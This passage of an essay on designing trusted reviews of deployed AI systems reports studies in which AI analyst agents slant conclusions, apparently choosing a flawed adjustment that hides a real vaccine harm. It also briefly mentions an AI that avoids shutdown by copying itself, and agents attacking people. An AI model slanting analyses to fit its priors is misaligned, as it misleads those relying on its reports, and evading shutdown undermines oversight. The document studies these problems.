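Copies of the same AI model may choose different methods because, as *When AI Analysts Disagree* points out, many questions have no single best one. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that an AI model's analysis of the same data can differ between runs even with identical settings.

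Bertran and colleagues ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets, including the soccer records. They told some that the hypothesis was plausible and others that it was implausible, and encouraged still others to look for supporting results. The first two instructions made only a modest difference. But the analysts most strongly encouraged to find support concluded that the hypothesis was right 34 to 66 percentage points more often than those told it was implausible, depending on the dataset. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou gave agents opposing prior beliefs and found that the agents often reached opposite conclusions from the same data.

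A second AI system checked every run in Bertran and colleagues' experiment and rejected a third of them, including more than half of those from analysts told to look for support. The instructions still shifted the conclusions of the runs that passed. An audit of whether an analysis is sound can't detect that someone steered the analyst towards one sound method over another.

### The same numbers under different labels

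Yang tested whether agents would slant an analysis without being told to. Yang gave four agents from different developers made-up data on three topics. For the medical topic, each agent received 20,000 patient records and had to determine whether an exposure causes throat cancer. The numbers stayed the same, but the exposure was labeled as alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or just "X". Before the experiment, Yang had each agent compare the claims in pairs, and all four ranked alcohol as the most likely cause and the vaccine as the least likely.

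In the first set of records, the exposure caused cancer. An agent could find this by adjusting for patients' characteristics before the exposure. If it also adjusted for later doctor visits and medication, which the exposure could affect, the estimated harm shrank or disappeared. Three of the four agents consistently concluded that alcohol caused cancer, but usually did not conclude that a vaccine did when given the same numbers.

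Strong priors alone could explain this. To test for motivated reasoning, Yang made a second set of records in which the exposure was harmless but the same unwise adjustment made it look harmful. An agent that sincerely thought the adjustment suited vaccines better than alcohol should favor it for vaccines in both sets, while an agent protecting a conclusion should use it only when it gives the expected answer.

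| Agent | Harmful exposure: alcohol | Harmful exposure: vaccine | Harmless exposure: alcohol | Harmless exposure: vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of runs in which the agent based its final answer on the unwise adjustment. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in two-thirds of the vaccine runs when the adjustment hid a real harm, and never when it would have created a false one. GLM-5.2 shows the clearest reversal. In the logs for the harmful exposure, Opus ran about four more commands after first fitting the correct model if the exposure was labeled a vaccine, and one if it was labeled alcohol.

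Gemini's behavior looks more like the effect of an ordinary strong prior. It seldom chose the unwise adjustment for vaccines but still usually did not conclude that the vaccine was harmful, so it must mostly have discounted an estimate it had calculated correctly.

Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning "suggestive", which seems right, because an honest analyst could also judge a method partly by its answer. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure that a vaccine is harmless and has two methods that seem equally good, exactly one of which gives the right answer. If one finds harm and the other doesn't, the analyst should be 99% sure that the one finding harm is wrong. This defense is weaker for the agents, because their two methods weren't equally good. The files described the visits and medication as measured during follow-up, which should have made the agents wary whatever the results were.

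Clearer instructions helped. GLM-5.2 originally found the vaccine harmful in 12% of runs. This rose to 28% when Yang specified that the question was about the exposure's total effect, and to 46% when the files also stated that the visits and medication came after the exposure. GLM-5.2 found alcohol harmful in 100% of runs under all three sets of instructions.

The other topics gave similar results. Agents estimated more vote-rigging when identical election data came from Venezuela than from the United States, and gave an invasion better odds when Turkey was attacking Cyprus than when China was attacking Taiwan. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent, and its verdict changed noticeably with the label only in the election task. Yang reports that it often applied a fixed rule regardless of the intermediate results, so this kind of slant may not be inevitable.

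### Using an AI agent as a reviewer

An agent that mixes its own beliefs into an analysis creates a problem even if its reasoning is perfectly rational. Suppose a regulator who already thinks driverless cars are safe asks an agent to analyze crash records. If the agent shares that belief and lets it settle a close judgment, the regulator will treat the report as new evidence and count the same belief twice. The hospital readers who remembered ambiguous reports as clear ones made a similar mistake.

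*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* recommends using models from at least two providers. This guards against the quirks of one model, but not against beliefs that all of them share. Yang's four agents ranked the claims the same way on almost every topic. A standard checklist of methods would also miss some slants. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' analyses fell outside the categories they had prepared.

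Making analyses easy to run also helps anyone who wants a particular answer. If only 20% of sound analyses favor a company's product, a company that runs 20 independent ones has a 99% chance of getting at least one it likes. It could publish that one with its code and data, and the analysis would pass an audit. A reader who suspects this should give the result as little weight as the statistician gave the sepsis vendor's report.

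One advantage of AI reviewers over human ones is that a client can test them on the actual job. A regulator could give an agent the same crash records labeled as Waymo's, then as Tesla's, then as an unnamed company's, and see whether the verdict changes. Yang didn't test whether agents have strong beliefs about such companies, so nobody should assume the agents are neutral.

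## Review designs that could resist partisan readings

Different causes of disagreement need different remedies. If the hospital randomly chose which wards got the sepsis software, it could estimate how many patients would have died without it, but the vendor could still withhold the logs. An investigator who obtained the logs might still disagree with the vendor about whether deaths or false alarms mattered more. A reader determined to see the software removed could still dismiss the entire review. Several of the most useful designs also have to be in place before anyone knows the result, because afterwards each side can see which choice would help it.

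### Choices made before launch

The easiest protection is to write down the outcome measure and the comparator before switching the system on. This makes it harder to change the measure later, as the Army did when it replaced "intercepted" with "warhead kill". The best evidence comes from medicine, where Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Ordinary care had probably improved in the meantime, which would make new treatments look less impressive, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole drop.

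A written plan helps only if someone compares it with the final report. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that in 58 of them, researchers had left out a planned outcome or added a new one without saying so. The plan also has to define the measure, not just name it. Meta kept reporting the prevalence of hate speech after January 2025, but it had changed the rule for what counted.

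Automatic recording helps with disputes over what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools an agent could use, and make them available to investigators. Researchers could replay Mythos 5's attack because the UK institute had the transcripts, but nobody could do anything similar for Patriot.

Whoever holds a log can still edit it or refuse to release it. In aviation, withholding evidence can be a crime. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly conceals or withholds part of a civil aircraft after an accident, or property that was on board, can go to prison for up to ten years. To guard against editing, an operator can send an outside body a cryptographic hash of each day's log, a short code computed from the file. An altered file would produce a different code, so the outside body can later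 check the log for changes without seeing its contents, though it can't tell whether the log was complete when the hash was made.

The third choice is how to introduce the system. Many organisations can't install software everywhere at once, so they can draw lots for the order. The wards still waiting then show roughly what would have happened without it. In the late 1990s Mexico did this with Progresa, a program that paid poor families whose children attended school and clinics. Of 506 villages, 320 chosen by lot started about a year and a half before the rest, and school enrolment and health improved more in those villages. When an opposition party won the presidency in 2000, it kept the program and expanded it. Few programs have survived a change of government so well, but Progresa was also popular, so the evaluation can't be the only reason.

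A staggered rollout has the same weaknesses as the police trials in Shreveport and Philadelphia. There may be too few districts to detect a realistic effect, and staff may lose interest. Once every ward has the software, there is also nothing left to compare it with, so a one-year rollout won't detect an effect that takes three years to appear.

### Analysts who can't see the answer

Particle physicists often use blind analysis, which hides an experiment's result from them until they have decided how to analyze it. A hospital could do the same when it reviews AI software. Suppose the wards with the software had 20 fewer deaths than the others. A colleague outside the team adds a secret number, say 35, to the difference, so the analysts see 15 more deaths. The colleague reveals the 35 only after the analysts have decided which patients to exclude and which method to use, and have written those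 decisions down. Analysts who hope the software works can't keep looking for mistakes until they get the answer they want, because they don't know the real result while they are making these decisions.

The clearest evidence that hiding information matters comes from medicine. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) collected 21 trials in which two sets of assessors judged the same outcomes, but only one set knew which patients had received the treatment. The assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average, though most of them were presumably trying to be fair.

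Reviews of AI systems often depend on judgment calls. In the driverless-car crash study, researchers read crash descriptions and decided which crashes a person would have reported to the police. They could have worked from descriptions that omitted the company's name and were mixed with descriptions of crashes involving human drivers. Blinding would sometimes fail, since a report that mentions an empty driver's seat reveals that the car was driverless. It also doesn't help with readers, who see the conclusion first and can immediately look for flaws, as the students in the death penalty experiment did.

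### Opponents who design one study

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand what result would count against each side. This addresses disputes over the outcome measure and the comparator. It also makes motivated objections harder to make, because critics who helped choose the test can't easily call it unfair.

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations about their experience. Most said the work was harder than their other research but better, and 27 would do it again. About a third reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, a quarter reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. None said the results favored their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their beliefs enough.

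These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied to the survey. They also suggest that the method doesn't eliminate motivated reasoning. Isch and colleagues point out that many of the projects did end with both sides partly right, in which case small changes of mind would be reasonable. But if participants in all 13 projects had read their results honestly, one might expect at least one of them to have admitted losing.

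The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on a much larger disagreement in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction. It asked them to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

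| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

At the end, the worried group still rated a catastrophe more than 160 times as likely as the sceptics did. The small movement in estimates wasn't all due to the exercise. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

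The participants also looked for cruxes, questions due to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI that could operate on its own and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Even that question is open to interpretation, because an AI might avoid shutdown by renting spare copies of itself from several cloud companies or by breaking into secure private data centers, which would be far harder.

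I would not take this as proof that opponents can never agree about a deployed system.

The forecasters were arguing about events up to 77 years away, but the evidence about a past deployment already exists. Reviewers with joint access to it could settle particular points, as the physicists' panel hoped to do with the Army's scores for each Scud.

Reviewers could also commit in advance to how they will react to each result. Before the hospital's trial ends, the doctor and the statistician can each write down how probable every result would be if the software worked and if it didn't, which fixes their likelihood ratios. Either of them can still distrust an unwelcome result later, but will have to explain what has changed.

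Opponents can also compromise on a test that neither side cares about. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from one such project on consciousness, warns that looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to one that is peripheral to the theories. Supporters and critics of predictive policing, for example, might agree to measure how often officers visit the areas the software marks, which would not show any effect on burglary.

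### When forty cases in a hundred are missing

Suppose a safety team reviews 100 incidents in which software was supposed to prevent some harm. The team can score only 60, and 40 of those are successes. It would be natural to report a success rate of 67% (40 of 60), but that assumes the missing cases went like the others. Bounds drop the assumption:

lowest rate = successes ÷ all cases = 40 ÷ 100 = 40%

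highest rate = (successes + missing cases) ÷ all cases = (40 + 40) ÷ 100 = 80%

The gap between the two figures always equals the share of cases that are missing. Reporting both therefore shows how much is unknown, and lets readers work out what each side must assume about the missing cases. A critic who says that the software failed more often than it worked must assume that fewer than 10 of the 40 missing cases were successes. That is a success rate under 25%, compared with 67% among the scored cases. A supporter who claims a 75% success rate must assume that at least 35 of the 40 were successes. The two sides can then discuss why those cases are missing.

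The team can also narrow the range by tracking down a random sample of the missing cases. If it samples 10 and finds 5 successes, the bounds become 45% and 75%, and the best single estimate becomes 60%.

Bounds don't protect against bad scoring, such as the many kills Patriot's crews recorded that never happened. They can also be too wide to help anyone decide, and people quote the end they like, as they did with GAO's 9%. Admitting uncertainty probably wouldn't ruin a reviewer's reputation, though. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving people a numerical range only slightly reduced their trust in the number or its source. No experiment seems to have tested whether ranges bring opposing readers closer together.

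Publishing several teams' analyses produces another kind of range, which comes from the analysts' choices rather than from missing cases. The immigration experiment showed how wide this range can be. Readers can still pick the team they prefer, so the analyses are useful mainly for showing which choices change the result. If the result depends on whether a study includes freeways, people can argue about whether it should. Each side should nominate some of the teams, since teams with the same beliefs may all make the same choices.

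### Companies supply facts, the board writes the conclusions

The NTSB, which is still investigating the Waymo crash in Santa Monica, has roughly 400 employees and handles about 2,000 aviation cases and 500 other transport cases a year. It can't employ an expert on every aircraft, so it relies on the companies involved. As the NTSB's *The Party System* explains, the agency names certain companies and organisations as "parties". These parties lend it technical staff, who report to the NTSB during the investigation, but they may not send lawyers. Each party in a group checks that group's factual report, which then goes into a public file.

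The companies take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. They can propose a cause and safety recommendations, but these also go into the public file, so anyone can see what a manufacturer wanted the report to say. The agency's five members then vote on the probable cause, according to NTSB guidance (2024). By law, no more than three can belong to the same political party.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of accidents and leaves liability to the courts. The U.S. Code bars lawyers from using any part of a Board accident report in a civil suit for damages, although the Board's own rules let them use its factual reports. An engineer can therefore help establish a cause with less fear that the Board's conclusion will be used against the company in a lawsuit. *Beyond Training* (2026), which looks for lessons for AI, argues that operators, regulators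 and investigators need to be separate bodies because otherwise operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

A recent NTSB investigation gave politicians from both parties the same account of a crash to work from. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington, and the next day President Trump suggested that diversity policies were to blame. The NTSB's final report had 74 findings and 50 recommendations. In March 2026 the NTSB (2026) thanked the Republican chairs and senior Democrats of two House committees for accepting its help with a bill to carry out the recommendations. One bill doesn't prove that voters changed their minds.

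The obvious weakness of this arrangement is that people with a stake in the answer help collect the evidence. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* found that the arrangement works well in most circumstances, but that conflicts of interest could damage an investigation's integrity or appear to. The Congressional Research Service (2006) described concerns that companies were lobbying NTSB officials over the scope and wording of findings. Some experts wanted the NTSB to rely more on government laboratories and universities.

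### The board that lost its members

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, under an executive order, to try to do something similar for computer security. Its members were federal officials and experts from private companies. In 2024 it bluntly concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and that the company could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into American officials' email.

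But the board had no power to demand evidence. At a Senate hearing that January, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council argued that subpoenas would help when companies had profits to protect, but another witness disagreed (The Washington Times, 2024). According to the newspaper, conflicts of interest would also be hard to remove, because security experts move between government and industry and the leading firms have government clients.

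In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, along with those of the Department of Homeland Security's other advisory committees. The dismissals left unfinished the board's review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against American phone companies. Because an executive order had created the board, officials could end its members' terms without having to object to a finding or interfere with a draft.

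A board that Congress creates by law is harder to abolish, but its members have less job security than they used to. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*, 2026), though on the same day it protected a member of the Federal Reserve's board (Roll Call, *Supreme Court stops Trump firing of Fed board member*, 2026). The change in presidential practice has already affected the NTSB, where a judge upheld Trump's firing of board member Alvin Brown (Moore, *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim*, 2026). Limiting each party to three of the board's five seats can't guarantee balance if a president can remove the other two members.

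### Do independent inquiries persuade partisans?

The survey evidence is discouraging. In *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion*, Nyhan (2010) ran many experiments to test whether people find a claim more convincing if they hear that someone made it under oath, in court or before Congress. Hearing this rarely made a significant difference. In *Attitudes Toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*, Miller and Reeves ran four experiments and found that a president wins no more approval by handing a decision to a commission than by acting alone.

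A commission that one side distrusts may even widen the partisan divide. Election Updates, a blog hosted by the California Institute of Technology, described a survey about the voter-fraud commission that Trump created in 2017. After reading a statement about fraud, 61% of the Republicans who had followed the commission most closely said they were more concerned, compared with 55% of Republicans overall. Among the most attentive Democrats, 72% were unmoved, compared with 55% of Democrats overall. People who follow such news closely tend to be stronger partisans to begin with, so the commission itself may not have caused these differences.

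Support from both parties looks more promising than a label such as "independent". In a survey experiment about an energy law, *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* found that asking people to form an accurate opinion affected how far party loyalty steered their views, as did support that crossed party lines without being a consensus of both parties. Just Security's *How a January 6 Commission Can Succeed*, which draws on research into several dozen commissions, also stresses bipartisan credibility, along with a scope narrow enough for members to finish the work.

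An independent body might also matter because of its effect on politicians. *Can Institutional Reform Protect Election Certification* describes an experiment on voters who believed that the 2020 election was unfair. These voters supported politicians who called the election stolen but certified it anyway less than politicians who said the same thing but left certification to an independent commission. The commission gave politicians a way to avoid overturning a result without being punished for it, and it didn't have to convince those voters. A mayor whose supporters hate driverless cars might similarly find it easier to accept a safety board's finding than to reach the same conclusion alone.

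None of these experiments involved a technical investigation into why a machine failed. People may be less likely to take a partisan position on a braking distance than on voter fraud, at least at first.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes on X builds cross-party support into its arithmetic. It predicts how each user will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

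Here μ is the average rating and iᵤ is how generously user u tends to rate. The software infers fᵤ and fₙ, the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, from the pattern of past ratings. It receives no information about politics, but the scale tends to run from left to right. When a user and a note are on the same side, the last term is positive, so the formula predicts a higher rating. The remaining term, iₙ, measures the support that shared viewpoint doesn't explain. In the basic version, X shows a note only if iₙ reaches about 0.4.

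Suppose 90 raters are on the left and 10 are on the right. All 90 on the left like one note, but nobody on the right does. Another note appeals to 63 people on the left and 7 on the right, which is 70% of each group. The first note would win a majority vote, with 90% support to the second's 70%, but Community Notes would favor the second because it appeals to both groups.

The notes that get published seem to be accurate. Allen and colleagues (2024) checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97% of them entirely accurate. Notes about a politician's motives may do worse, because motives are harder to check than facts about vaccines. Delay is a bigger problem. Renault, Restrepo Amariles and Troussel (2024) found that adding a note cut further reposts by almost half, but concluded that notes may come too late to reduce a false post's total spread by much.

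Requiring agreement also means that many accurate notes never appear. In 2024 CCDH examined 283 misleading posts about the American election for which users had proposed accurate notes, and X wasn't showing the notes on 209 of them. CCDH chose the posts, and X had sued it the year before, but one would expect this result when a true statement embarrasses one side. A review board that borrowed the idea should therefore publish every finding and mark the ones both camps endorsed, so that neither camp could block a finding by refusing to agree.

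### What the new AI laws require

Current AI laws mostly get information to governments faster and leave the investigation to the company. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of AI systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models must investigate serious incidents themselves. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that nothing specifically requires system providers to report what they find, although a code of practice goes further for model providers. The act requires authorities to respond, for instance with a recall, only after serious incidents with high-risk systems. For the models, the European Commission decides whether to intervene, and the provider proposes what the regulator should do.

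California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the public gets an anonymized yearly summary. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours. In both states the company keeps the logs and decides how to describe the cause in its report.

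Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that the OpenAI breach in Australia happened in June and that the company learned of it in August. According to the Australian prime minister, OpenAI sent its findings to a general government inbox on September 10. A 72-hour deadline starting when OpenAI found out would have led to disclosure one to five weeks earlier, but it would not have shortened the time before anyone noticed the breach. A breach with minor effects also might not count as a critical incident under California's definition, which focuses on deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk.

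Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. A yearly audit is a good way to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but it isn't an inquiry into why a particular agent attacked a particular stranger. Its usefulness also depends heavily on who hires the auditor and what the auditor may publish.

A federal bill could displace all three state laws on these subjects. It would require independent audits and transparency reports, and a Republican and a Democrat introduced it together, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that developers and the public could report incidents through a confidential channel, but criticizes the bill for leaving out whistleblower protection. Employees are often the only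 people outside management who know that a log exists, so without that protection the channel may receive few reports.

Confidential reports can still be useful when analyzed together. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes how analysts look across many incidents for recurring contributing factors, which may show up even when no single case is conclusive. But a reader who distrusts the companies has little reason to trust an anonymized summary of their reports.

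### Proposals for an AI investigation board

In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. As Johnson describes it, the board could subpoena witnesses and would employ its own engineers and forensic experts. It would investigate hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses, and would not assign legal fault. Markey's argument is about who controls investigations. Outside groups such as METR get access to the companies, but the companies control the scope, terms and length of the work.

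| Board | Members | Can demand evidence | Assigns legal fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Five, at most three from one party | Yes | No |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022–2025 | Officials and private experts | No | No |
| Markey's proposed board | Five, at most three from one party | Yes | No |

Markey's board would not have covered most of the disputes over deployed systems. A military strike such as the one on Minab, a wrongly removed post, and a driverless car that hits a child are all outside its remit. The breach in Australia might be too, since the portal belonged to a foreign government.

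Other proposals came in quick succession. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series* on a proposed review board with support from both parties. PYMNTS describes a Republican bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would have companies report high-risk incidents to the federal government. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) calls for a bipartisan commission and for independent reviewers to start working inside the companies right away. According to StateScoop, a more modest framework proposed in Utah would have companies in the state's AI testing program pledge to publish the findings of their investigations, much as the NTSB does.

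Cost is a fair objection to a new board. The NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* reports that the agency's workforce fell from 445 in the 2024 fiscal year to 416 in September 2025, and that the agency expected more departures. A new board would compete with AI companies for the same engineers while offering government pay. It would have to choose a few cases a year to investigate fully and leave the rest to the companies, and its choice of cases would attract accusations of bias.

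Companies also have good reasons to keep some records secret, since a log may contain customers' data or working attack code. Accident investigators have faced a similar problem for decades, because cockpit recordings can contain a pilot's last words. The U.S. Code restricts the release of these recordings, and a court that needs an unpublished part must keep it under seal. The UK institute and Anthropic handled the Mythos 5 transcripts in a comparable way. Military records are harder to handle because the officials who decide what is secret may be the ones under review.

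Industry capture is harder to prevent through better legislation, because most people who understand these models well have worked for the companies that make them, own shares in one, or hope to be hired by one. The NTSB lets experts with a stake in the outcome supply facts publicly but excludes them from drawing the conclusions. This is probably the best approach available, despite its flaws.

Some legislators doubt that new rules are needed. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that at a House hearing on December 2, 2026, Democrats signaled that they wanted new safeguards, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws. White, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, also reports that members thought current legislation might be enough. Existing law can punish a hack,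 but it doesn't require prosecutors to explain to the public why the agent did it.

### A review built from these parts

For the sepsis software, a review that used the best-supported designs might go like this:

1. Before launch, the hospital publishes what it will count and what it will compare. It could count deaths from any cause per 1,000 admissions, so that extra diagnoses of mild sepsis can't improve the figure, and compare the software with the old paper checklist.
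2. The hospital draws lots for the order in which wards get the software. If it has too few wards to detect a realistic effect, it recruits other hospitals.
3. The software records every alert and every response, and an outside body receives a hash of each day's log.
4. The doctor and the statistician write down how probable each possible result would be if the software worked and if it didn't.
5. Analysts whom the vendor doesn't pay settle their methods while the true result is hidden from them. The vendor supplies facts and checks them, but has no say in the conclusions.
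6. The report gives bounds wherever cases are missing, prints any dissent, and comes with enough data for a hostile reader to redo the work.
7. If a patient dies after a nurse dismisses an alert, a separate investigator with the power to demand the logs looks for the causes, and leaves the question of who should pay to a court.
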